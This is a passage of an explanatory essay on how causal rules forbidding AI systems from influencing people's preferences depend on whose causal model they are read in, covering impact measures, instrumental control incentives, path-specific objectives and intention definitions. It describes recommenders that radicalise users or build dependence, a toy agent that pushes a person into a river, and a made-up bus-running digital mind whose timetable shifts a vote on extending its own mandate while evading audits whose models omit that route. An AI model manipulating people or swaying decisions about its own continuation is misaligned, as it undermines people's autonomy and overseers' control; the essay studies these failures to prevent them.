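# How causal bans on influencing people depend on the agent's own causal model

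## What a causal ban on influence says, and whose model it is read in

A causal ban on influence is a rule, stated in terms of cause and effect, that forbids an AI system or other digital mind from changing what people choose, believe or want. The strictest version forbids any effect on a person's preferences. Milder versions forbid the system from using those preferences as a means to its goal, or from affecting them on purpose. Every version needs an account of what causes what, because an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the system had acted otherwise, and nobody can observe the latter.

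The wish behind such a rule appears in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its AI model Claude should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make their own choices, even ones that may harm them. Claude may voice concern, but the decision stays with the person.

A causal rule such as "Do not cause changes in people's preferences" seems to leave less to judgement than a word like "respect", but an engineer can check it only with a model of how people react to what the system does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) contains a numerical version of such a rule. It compares the system's policy with a default policy, called the baseline. It measures the distance between the preferences one would expect a person to have under each policy, and caps both the total distance over time and the distance added at each step. The formula is exact, but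 the expected preferences have to come from the model, so the cap is only as reliable as the model.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which, and rules that give each variable's value from its causes. A variable is anything that can take more than one value. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three variables. A recommender system chooses posts (D), which are either political or apolitical. The posts affect the user's opinion (O), and posts and opinion together affect the user's clicks (U), which the system tries to maximise. Its designers want the clicks, but they do not want the system to get them by influencing the user's opinion. O is therefore the protected variable, which is the human choice, belief or preference that the rule forbids the agent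 to influence.

Once the system has a fixed policy for choosing posts, the rules of the model are three equations:

D = f(ε₁)

O = g(D, ε₂)

U = h(D, O, ε₃)

The ε terms are background noise, representing whatever affects a variable but does not appear in the model. For O, that might be the user's upbringing or a conversation at work. All the randomness in the model comes from these terms. Given their values, the equations determine everything else.

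To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. For example, do(D = political) means showing political posts regardless of anything else in the model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this treatment to distinguish intervening on a variable from observing it. Observing a variable gives evidence about its causes as well as its effects, whereas intervening on it can change only its effects. Suppose political posts tend to strengthen opinions. If an analyst observes that a user holds strong political opinions, it is more likely that the system had been showing her such posts. If a persuasive teacher who knows nothing of her feed gives her those opinions, that is an intervention on O. It removes the arrow from D to O, so her opinions no longer carry any information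 about the posts, although her clicks may still change as a result.

The ban concerns interventions on D. In this model, "the posts do not influence the user's opinion" means that O would be the same under do(D = political) as under do(D = apolitical), for every value of the noise. If no chain of arrows leads from D to O, this is true whatever the equations are. If there is an arrow from D to O, changing the posts would change the opinion in at least one setting of the other variables. Leaving out an arrow therefore asserts that there is no direct effect, which is a strong assumption.

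The choice of variables matters just as much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, whether one variable affects another directly depends on which variables the model includes, since adding one that lies between them may turn a single arrow into a chain. The modeller assumes that any omitted factors stay at values that keep the equations correct. In the encyclopedia's example, the flame of a gas grill depends on the gas level and the igniter in the model, but in reality it also depends on oxygen, and the equations hold as long as there is enough of it. Similarly, a modeller who leaves a user's friends out of a model of the recommender assumes that the friends stay as they are, and this assumption fails if the posts are changing them too.

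### What it means for an agent to have a model

An agent that chooses actions for their consequences needs some way to predict those consequences, which researchers usually call its world model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines a world model as a pair of rules. One gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. The other, T(z′ | z, a), gives the probability that the world moves to state z′ if it is in state z and the agent takes action a. The second rule is the causal part of the model because it specifies the effects of actions. If the states z do not include a protected variable, such as a person's opinion, in any form, then no action changes that variable in the model.

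The world may not follow these rules. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its world model, though usable, includes a map that mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

In some systems the world model is a separate component, so engineers can feed it an action and read off the predicted result. But Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is loose and covers learned simulators, video generators and much else. Zhu defines a world model as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By that definition, a neural network can have a world model without having any part that an engineer could identify as the model.

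Language models show how this can happen. Their basic training teaches them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text. If the text records an agent at work, with a task, an observation, an action, the next observation, and so on, a network learns a policy by predicting the actions and learns what those actions lead to by predicting the observations that follow. It learns both from one training objective and need not keep them separate. Its knowledge of what actions lead to may also be patchy. Zhu notes that a network can produce plausible sequences without having learned accurately what actions do, and that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long periods. Slow changes in what people want would seem hard to predict for both reasons.

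Some agents may have no explicit model of the world. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded, without learning to predict their effects. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites it as a prime example of adaptive behaviour without any explicit internal model. An auditor who wants to read a ban "in the agent's model" then has nothing to inspect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises a related practical problem with several definitions of intent, which refer to the agent's world model even though that model is often implicit and hard to access in language models and model-free agents.

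The alternative is to infer the model from the agent's behaviour. Halpern and Piermont proved in *Subjective Causality* (2024) that this is possible in principle. If a decision-maker's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, an observer can construct a causal model, a probability for the background factors and a utility function such that the decision-maker prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a stronger claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model, however its developers trained it. Levine cautions that results of this type establish which causal model an agent's competent choices imply, but not how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally. They also don't settle whose variables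 the recovered model should use.

"The agent's model" means the causal model that the agent holds, explicitly or implicitly, and uses to predict the effects of its actions. In some systems, this model is a component with an input and an output. In others, an observer attributes a model to the agent from outside, and two careful observers could attribute different ones.

### The world, the agent's model and the reference model

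A question about whether a system influenced somebody may concern the world, the system's own model or a third party's model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these in its notation. The paper studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, which requires one causal model for the true structure of the environment (M\*) and another for the agent's beliefs about it (Mᴬ). A footnote adds that a fuller treatment would also give the evaluator a model (Mᴱ), since the people who check the agent's answers can be wrong too.

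A causal model of this last sort, one that designers, auditors or regulators hold and use to judge the agent, is a reference model. A route is a chain of causes in the world that leads from the agent's action to a protected variable. An unmodelled route exists in the world and is missing from the model in which someone evaluates the rule, whether that is the agent's model or a reference model. (Talk of routes "in the world" is itself open to dispute. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, a paper on how children and adults choose their causal interventions (2025), raises the possibility that there is no single causal structure independent of all agents.)

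*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same causal diagram can represent either what an agent believes or how things really are. It illustrates the difference with an old example from the philosophy of intention. Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The pedestrian and the uncle are one person in a diagram of the facts, but two people in a diagram of Louis's beliefs, where his swerving car affects only the pedestrian. The claim "Louis's driving did not harm his uncle" is therefore true in Louis's model, although it is false of the world.

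The same split can occur with the recommender. Suppose a user scrolls past a political post without reading it, her friends see it and argue about it over dinner, and the argument changes her mind. The claim "Showing the post did not influence her" is then false of the world. It is true in the model of a system that predicts clicks and treats her opinion as a fixed trait, but false for auditors whose diagram includes her friends. Conversely, the system may have learned from its data that such posts influence users through their friends, while the auditors' diagram contains only the feed and the user. The auditors then clear an action that is influence according to the agent's own model. An agent whose model contains an arrow that the world lacks will also hold back from harmless actions.

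Designers sometimes make a system's causal model inaccurate on purpose. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal to optimise a system inside a causal model in which its outputs have no effect on certain parts of the user's state. The aim is good, since a system with such a model has no reason to plan on changing the user. But the outputs still affect the user, even though "the output does not influence the user" is true by construction in the system's model.

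If a ban refers to the agent's own causal model, what it forbids can also change as the agent learns, even if the world stays the same. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) formalizes an agent that does not know the true causal model. The agent assigns probabilities to many candidate models, acts, observes part of the result and updates the probabilities. An action that the ban permitted last week can therefore be forbidden today.

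All of this assumes that the true model and the agent's model have the same variables. Friedl and colleagues make this assumption and list it among the limits of their work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treated translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Carroll and colleagues apply this problem to influence. An AI system may not distinguish between a person's preferences, the person's beliefs and the system itself, and its planning would then not look like planning to influence anybody, even if influence is the result. That system's model may have no counterpart to the protected variable, in which case the statement about influence is neither true nor false in the model until somebody supplies a translation.

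Whose model the ban is read in matters more as agents become more capable, because an agent can come to know more routes of influence than the people who wrote the rule. Friedl and colleagues write that advanced AI systems may know far more than their developers or users, and they describe two ways this can happen. An agent may have access to more information, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when he pointed a telescope at Neptune, a planet that other astronomers had only inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Or it may get more out of the same information. A drone and its operator can both receive the full feed from a laser scanner, but the drone may be much better at judging the shapes and distances of nearby objects because the operator cannot interpret the raw points. An agent with a comparable lead in its knowledge of people could have a model that includes routes to their preferences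 found in nobody else's.

This leaves two questions about any causal ban on influence. How does what the ban forbids depend on what the agent's model contains? And if we shouldn't use that model to determine what the ban forbids, what could we use instead?

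## Three forms of the ban and where each consults a causal model

The strict ban forbids any effect on the protected variable. Of the two milder bans, one forbids using the variable as a means and the other forbids affecting it intentionally. An action can violate one of these bans without violating another.

In a made-up example, the recommender can show a user either an apolitical post, which is the baseline, or a political one. The apolitical post leaves her opinions mild, while the political one makes them strong. Strong opinions make her click more on everything. The table gives her weekly clicks, with separate rows for a dull political post and a lively one.

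| Post | Clicks if her opinions are mild | Clicks if her opinions are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical (baseline) | 5 | 9 |
| Political, dull | 4 | 8 |
| Political, lively | 6 | 10 |

Three of these six numbers describe situations that never arise, in which someone sees the apolitical post and comes away with strong opinions, or sees a political post and keeps mild ones. The second and third bans depend on these three numbers, so somebody has to get them from a causal model.

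### No effect

The strictest ban compares the protected variable under the agent's action a with the same variable under the baseline ā:

TE(a, ā; O, ε) = O_a(ε) − O_ā(ε)

O_a(ε) is the opinion the user would have under do(D = a), given the background noise ε. The total effect is the difference between O_a(ε) and O_ā(ε), where ā is the comparison action, and it includes all routes from the action to the opinion. A strict ban requires this effect to be zero for every value of the noise. A looser ban uses a distance measure δ and a threshold c, and requires E[δ(O_a, O_ā)] ≤ c.

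Both political posts in the example break the strict ban, no matter how many clicks they get. But a post can comply if its effects on the user's opinion cancel out. If it strengthens her opinion but also annoys her friends, who then talk her out of it, the total effect may be zero.

A strict ban rules out a lot of harmless behaviour. Carroll and colleagues point out that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are useful because they do. One of their examples is a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, whose purpose is to change what students believe. People can also ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a recommender to get them to learn more maths. A threshold permits small effects of every kind but doesn't separate the welcome ones from the rest.

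The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. The simplest choice is the person's initial state, but people change without being manipulated, and many of the changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. Designers can instead estimate how the person would have changed without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues list several alternatives that could serve as this baseline: posts in random order, newest posts first, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Some users might become more polarised without the system, and a strict ban would then require the system to leave them as polarised as they would have been without it.

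Designers can build the ban into the system's objective by subtracting a penalty, so the system maximises U − λδ(O_a, O_ā), where λ is the penalty's weight. Researchers call this an impact measure. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, observes that the penalty gives the system a new reason to control the user's opinions, because they now enter its score directly. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, add that such a system may try to stop a user from developing new interests, since these could move her away from the baseline. Carey thinks an impact measure suits cases where the designers know how the variable should behave. For example, if political content creators are drawing users into extremism, the designers may want the recommender to counteract their influence.

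The system uses its causal model to estimate O_ā(ε), which nobody can observe once the system has acted. If it checks the ban before acting, it also has to predict O_a(ε).

Carey notes that designers can avoid part of this problem by comparing the distribution of opinions across many people under the two policies, which they can measure in an experiment. However, this comparison misses changes that offset each other. If a system moves 50 users from left to right and 50 others from right to left, the distribution stays the same although 100 people have changed their minds.

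Without an experiment, the verdict depends entirely on the model. If the model has no chain of arrows from the posts to the user's opinions, the total effect is zero for any choice of distance, threshold and baseline.

### No use as a means

Designers may accept that a recommender changes its users somewhat and object only if it gains by changing them. Everitt and colleagues made this idea precise as the instrumental control incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had already defined a version of it to fix a flaw in an earlier concept. Under the earlier concept, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if the program could not do so. The newer concept covers only variables that the agent can influence.

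The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion O if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is an alternative post d such that

E_π\*[U_{O_d} | pa] ≠ E_π\*[U | pa]

Here pa is what the system observes before it chooses. The right-hand side is the expected number of clicks under the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected number if the system shows the same post but the user has the opinions she would have had after seeing d. In the example, the lively post earns 10 clicks, but it would earn 6 if it left her with the mild opinions of somebody who had seen the apolitical post. The numbers differ, so the incentive exists. It also exists for the dull post, where the numbers are 8 and 4.

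In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the user's opinion, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the system's utility, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion.

A ban based on this concept forbids designers from building a system with such an incentive on a protected variable, but it permits side effects. If opinions didn't affect clicks, the system could change opinions with every post and still comply.

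Engineers can sometimes rule out the incentive without knowing any of the numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a causal diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to the utility through that variable. If no arrows lead from posts to opinions, O_d is the same for every d, so swapping one O_d for another changes nothing. Opinions may also change without affecting clicks, if no arrows lead from opinions to clicks.

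If there is such a path, one can always write equations that produce the incentive, for example by having each variable on the path copy the one before it. The path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

*MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method that scores each action by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, ignoring later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward in the diagram. An agent trained by the new method has one only on the state its action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval. But the diagram contains a path from the action through that state to the approval, so if the state includes the overseer's opinions, the agent still has an incentive to influence them.

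### Whose diagram the test uses

Carey describes the instrumental control incentive as a property of the real situation, whereas intention concerns the agent's beliefs. In practice, though, somebody has to draw the causal diagram. If designers or auditors draw it, they are using a reference model, and the result depends on how they choose to represent the system.

Carey illustrates this with a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. An analyst can treat the whole program as an agent that maximises reward. Its action affects the next state of the environment, which affects the reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the next state. The analyst can instead treat only the part of the program that picks the highest estimate as the agent. This agent's utility is the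 estimate, which depends on the present state and the action. The next state no longer lies on a path to the utility, so it becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. The program is physically the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a similar case with two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the environment for reward, although it does not meet the single-agent criterion for an instrumental control incentive. An auditor who looked only at the actor would therefore clear a system that steers its environment in the way the ban was meant to prevent.

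### Path-specific objectives

The graphical test can show that a system has an unwanted incentive, and a path-specific objective is a way to remove it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) note that it is difficult to write down which preferences users ought to have, so they propose giving the system no incentive to control users' preferences.

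The path-specific objective scores each action with the protected variable set to its baseline value:

score(a) = E[U(a, O_ā)]

This score is the expected number of clicks if the system shows post a while the user has the opinions she would have had under the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's expected clicks gives the path-specific effect, which is the part of the effect on clicks that does not pass through her opinions. For the dull political post, the score is 4 and the path-specific effect is 4 − 5 = −1, so the system shows the apolitical post. For the lively one, the score is 6 and the effect is 6 − 5 = +1, so the system shows it and the user's opinions still become strong.

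The objective thus forbids a choice that scores well only because it changes the user, but a choice that scores well for other reasons is allowed even if it also changes her. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained this way may still systematically affect the protected variable as a side effect.

Each step in computing the score depends on a causal model. Designers first decide which variables to protect. They then need a graph to identify the arrows into those variables from the action and from the rest of the environment. They must also estimate the variables' baseline values.

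Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy default policy. Designers who can't simulate that can use a rule for how the variable tends to change naturally, or freeze it at its initial value.

The estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, since that would bring the incentive back. Designers therefore need to know what the action affects. Suppose they estimate a user's natural opinions from those of her friends. If the system's posts also influence the friends, the system can raise its score by influencing them.

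Farquhar and colleagues explain that, for effects that last more than one time step, no experiment can determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions. Designers can build these assumptions into a simulated environment, but they may be false in the real world.

### The two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the path. The person's position is the protected variable.

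A standard agent barges the person aside, takes the short way and earns a return of 10. Farquhar and colleagues also computed an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 for barging, to judge the agents' behaviour. The standard agent's oracle return is −1. The agent with the path-specific objective treats the person as still standing on the path whatever the agent does. It therefore gains nothing by barging, so it takes the long way and scores 1 on both measures.

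They also tried a fallible version of this agent, which acted at random with 10 per cent probability at each step. Sometimes it pushed the person into the river by accident, which cleared the path, and it took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, and its oracle return was 0.9. The agent responds to changes in the protected variable, including those it caused by accident, but it doesn't plan to bring them about.

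The second experiment used a simulated recommender that David Krueger and two colleagues had built in 2020. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks chose articles for a sample of users and earned a reward for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and by assumption all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-performing networks replaced the worst. This kind of selection can favour networks that make their users more predictable.

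Farquhar and colleagues changed the score behind this selection so that it held user preferences at baseline values. In simulations with 100 random seeds, all three ways of estimating the baseline reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training, and simulating a default policy did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not suffer meaningfully, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Users' loyalty to the platform, which the researchers had chosen not to protect, changed about as much as before.

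Preferences still drifted, even under a completely random policy, because users in this environment grow more interested in whatever they see. A more accurate recommender shows the same topics more often and so speeds up the drift, whether or not it has an incentive to change users' preferences.

Both experiments show that the method removes the incentive when the designers know the causal structure. Farquhar and colleagues knew the rules of both environments and which variables represented the person's position and the users' preferences. The results don't show what happens when the graph is missing an arrow or the wrong variable is protected.

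According to the paper, designers have to define the graph and its variables, which is difficult in real settings because it is unclear how to divide up reality. They also have to observe the protected variable at least in part, which is hard for beliefs, and decide which variables deserve protection, which is an ethical choice.

The method is also safe only if the protected variable is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also describe how this could fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given her present outlook, also happens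 to radicalise her. A system that only wants to interest her will then radicalise her. One harmful example shows that a variable is unstable, but proving stability remains an open problem.

### What later work on incentives adds

Carey's thesis introduces the impact incentive to cover such side effects. There is an incentive to impact a set of variables W, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

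E[δ(W^π, W^π′)] > c

for a chosen distance δ and threshold c. In other words, the system can't do its best without moving W away from the baseline, whether or not it gains from the change. The lively post creates an impact incentive on the user's opinions even under the path-specific objective, because the best policy for that objective is to show it.

The graphical test for an impact incentive is also broader. It requires directed paths from the decision to W and to some utility, but these can be separate paths. Because the path to W must be in the model, this test also misses any route to the user's opinions that the diagram omits.

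The thesis also revises the recommender design that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which rewards the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. Carey instead rewards it for the clicks the user would give if she had seen content that left her opinions unchanged. Nobody can observe these hypothetical clicks, but Carey cites work by Micah Carroll and others showing that, under certain assumptions, designers can infer them from long records of a user's behaviour. The method treats gradual shifts in what she clicks as signs that her opinions have shifted.

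Another extension deals with systems that make several decisions, where whether an agent gains from influencing a variable can depend on its other decisions. Carey gives the example of a lock whose combination is 9, 9. If the agent sets the first digit correctly, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second. If it sets the first digit to 8, no second digit can open the lock, and the incentive disappears. An analyst can still use a single-decision diagram by treating the agent's other decisions as ordinary variables. If that diagram rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent however the agent makes those decisions.

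### No intended effect

The third ban forbids only effects the agent intends. Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He knows that the fire will destroy the car, but he does not intend this, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

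The formal definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. It requires a set of variables Y such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}]

The left-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the variables in Y were certain to take the values they have under π. If the condition holds for Y and for no smaller part of Y, the agent intends the outcomes in Y.

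Under the full definition, an agent also intends an outcome only in circumstances where its choice matters. For instance, if a user falls asleep with an app running, the recommender does not intend the extra viewing time, because it would have got that time whatever it showed her.

In the clicks example, a system that chooses the dull political post earns 8 clicks. If the user were certain to have strong opinions, the apolitical post would earn 9. The system's only reason to choose the dull post is therefore its effect on her opinions, so it intends that effect.

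The lively post is harder to classify. If the user were guaranteed to have strong opinions, the apolitical post would earn 9 clicks, fewer than the lively post's 10, so changing her opinions is not a sufficient reason by itself. The model might also have a variable for how entertaining she finds the post. If that variable and her opinions were both guaranteed to take their values under the lively post, the apolitical post would earn 10 clicks. Neither guarantee would be enough alone, so the system intends both effects. But if the model has no such variable and includes entertainment value only in the arrow from posts to clicks, no minimal set contains her opinions, so the system does not intend to change them. The system behaves the same way and has the same effect on the user in both models.

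Ward and colleagues interpret the model in this definition as the agent's own beliefs. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective causal model. One condition for this is that the outcome would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. So an agent never intends an outcome it believes it can't affect. An agent whose model has no path from its action to a person's preferences can't intend to change them, however much it actually does.

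Ward and colleagues make this exclusion deliberately, taking it from Hal Ashton's criteria for a definition of intent that would suit algorithms in a legal context. One criterion is that the agent must have foreseen the result, which rules out freak accidents. Another is that the foreseen result need not be likely, since otherwise people could attempt long-shot crimes without counting as intending them.

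There is a good case for these criteria. Most people would not say that Louis intended to kill his uncle by running over a pedestrian he did not recognise. Ward and colleagues also show that a definition can go wrong if it doesn't tie intention to what the agent believes it can cause. Under an earlier proposal by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a recommender would intend its users to watch by falling asleep with the app on, just because that is the best outcome for it. An agent choosing between actions can also only consider the effects it predicts, so it can at least follow a ban on intended effects.

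The drawback is that an agent doesn't break the ban if its model leaves out its influence on people. Two recommenders may show the same posts and change users' opinions equally, but only one whose model includes the change can break the ban. A developer who trains systems against intended influence could even produce one that complies because it predicts people badly. Law and ethics have other ways to handle unforeseen harm, such as asking what the agent should have foreseen, but these need a standard outside the agent's model.

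The definition also excludes side effects that the agent foresees but has no use for, as with Alice's car. Ashton's criteria allow such effects to count as indirectly intended. In his example, a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft indirectly intends the deaths of those on board. A ban that included indirect intent would cover more of the influence the agent knows about, but it would still miss any influence absent from the agent's model.

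Ward and colleagues offer a second definition, behavioural intention, for systems whose beliefs are hard to examine. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for the original behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the subjective one if the system makes the best choice under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

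Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

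In another test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had not intended to teach him how to make it. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. To choose between these explanations, an observer would have to know what GPT-4's causal model contained. Observers who use the behavioural test can avoid reading the agent's model only by assuming that their own causal model matches it.

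### Deliberately false models

Designers sometimes leave the arrow from the system's actions to the user out of its model on purpose. Carroll and colleagues call this hiding the incentive to influence people, and distinguish it from removing the incentive, for instance by restricting the system to actions that do not affect people.

The path-specific objective also hides the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues show that a policy optimal for this objective is also optimal for the ordinary objective in a modified model that omits the arrows from the agent's action and the rest of the environment into the protected variables. The incentive is absent because the modified model is false. Carey compares the agent's task to imagining that it cannot influence the variable. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals follow the same pattern, including one that freezes a model of the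 user's preferences and uses it to reward the system.

Designers may use the false model only to calculate the training score, in which case the trained system may still have an accurate model of how its posts affect people. Or the system itself may plan with the false model and predict that users will stay as they are. Designers then also have to stop it from correcting the model, because a system that keeps learning from its users will receive data in which stronger opinions follow political posts, and may restore the missing arrow from posts to opinions.

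If the design works, the system has no reason to plan changes in the user's opinions or to prevent them. Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider the second point an advantage over impact measures, because the user remains free to develop new interests. Like the fallible agent in the barging task, the system can also adapt to a person who has changed.

That ability to adapt can also cause harm. A post shifts a user's opinions slightly, the system observes the new opinions and shows her matching posts, and these shift her opinions further. According to its own model, the system never gains from changing her. Ward, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers and other such feedback loops. They suggest combining these objectives with other techniques, but note that an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

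The design also protects only what the designers put in the protected variable. In the recommender simulation, the networks could still gain by making users more loyal. Farquhar and colleagues regarded this as fair, since users became loyal in response to good recommendations. On a real platform, a measure of loyalty might also reflect habit or dependence, and the objective would then reward the system for creating them.

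The rest of the false model has to be accurate. Everitt and colleagues warn that a click model must predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not affected her opinions. If its training data come from users the system has already influenced, its predictions may include the influence that the design is supposed to ignore. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if it were offered individually.

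A false model can't be used to check whether the system complies with a ban. If the model has no arrows into the user's opinions, then in that model the total effect on them is zero, no path runs through them to the clicks, and the system can't intend to change them. Every policy passes all three tests, including one that radicalises its users. To find out how much users' opinions have changed, the designers need a second model that has the arrows they deleted from the first, or measurements of the users themselves.

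## How a route drops out of a model: a worked example

In a made-up town, a digital mind runs the buses, and residents will soon vote on whether to extend its mandate. A rule forbids it from influencing their votes. The digital mind is considering replacing the old timetable (D = 0, the baseline) with a new one (D = 1).

Many residents take the bus to the weekly market, where opponents of the mandate run a stall. Let T = 1 if a resident meets these opponents and T = 0 if she doesn't. The new timetable has fewer buses on market day, so fewer residents meet them:

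P(T = 1) = 0.6 under D = 0, and 0.2 under D = 1

A resident who has not met the opponents votes yes with probability 0.60. A resident who has met them votes yes with probability 0.35. In one formula:

P(yes) = 0.60 − 0.25T

Nothing else connects the timetable to the vote. The share of residents who vote yes is therefore

0.60 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45 under the old timetable

0.60 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.55 under the new one

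The new timetable turns a defeat into a victory. Of every 100 residents, 40 miss a conversation they would otherwise have had. If the opponents never push anyone towards yes, 10 of those 40 vote yes instead of no.

### Five models of the same town

Whether the digital mind counts as having influenced the vote depends on which model we use to evaluate the rule. The table shows the timetable's total effect on the yes-share in five models.

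| Model | Yes-share, old timetable | Yes-share, new timetable | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: arrows from timetable to meetings and from meetings to vote | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| No market: meetings and their arrows missing | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Shortcut: meetings missing, one arrow from timetable to vote | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Fixed market: meetings included as background noise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
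| Short horizon: model ends before the vote | none | none | 0 |

The no-market model covers routes, waiting times and fuel, as one might expect from a system built to run buses. It may also include the vote, with a yes-share of 0.45 taken from opinion polls, but no arrow runs from any of the digital mind's actions to the vote.

In the fixed-market model, the digital mind also knows that opponents campaign at the market, that 60 per cent of residents meet them, and that a meeting lowers the chance of a yes by 0.25. All of this is correct for the old timetable. But the 60 per cent is fixed in the model under any timetable, so the predicted chance of a yes is 0.60 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45 in both cases.

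Causal modellers call a variable exogenous if factors outside the model set its value, and endogenous if the model's own equations do. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, allow only endogenous variables to be causes or effects. Making the meetings exogenous therefore rules out influence on them before any calculation. Treating a variable as exogenous is often reasonable, as it was for oxygen in the gas-grill example, though Halpern and Pearl might want oxygen in the model for a fire on Mount Everest.

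People's preferences can end up in the background in the same way. Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) discusses Jack and Jill, who both stay at home while a Republican wins their district by a wide margin. Jack would normally have voted Republican and Jill Democrat. In a simple model, both abstentions count as causes of the Republican victory. If the modeller makes their preferences exogenous, only Jill's abstention does. Halpern calls this solution somewhat draconian, since it leaves no room for degrees of feeling and doesn't specify when a preference should move into the background. It would be worse in a model that a rule uses to protect preferences, because nothing in the model can influence an exogenous preference, so the rule would not protect it.

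Suppose the short-horizon model describes the market perfectly but covers only one month, and the vote is three months away. It correctly predicts that meetings will fall from 60 to 20 per 100 residents, but it does not include the vote, so it gives no prediction about how the vote will change. A program that adds up the changes in votes over the modelled month will still return zero, which an auditor could easily read as a finding that the timetable is harmless.

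The vote could expose some of these errors. The no-market and fixed-market models both predict a yes-share of 0.45, and the count will be 0.55. But this evidence arrives after the influence has happened, and a single result ten points above the polls has many possible explanations. The result can't contradict the short-horizon model, which makes no prediction about it.

### Leaving out a variable and leaving out an arrow

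Neither the no-market model nor the shortcut model contains the meetings, yet only the shortcut model shows the influence. To build the shortcut model, one writes the chance of a meeting as 0.6 − 0.4D and substitutes it into the formula for the vote:

P(yes) = 0.60 − 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4D) = 0.45 + 0.10D

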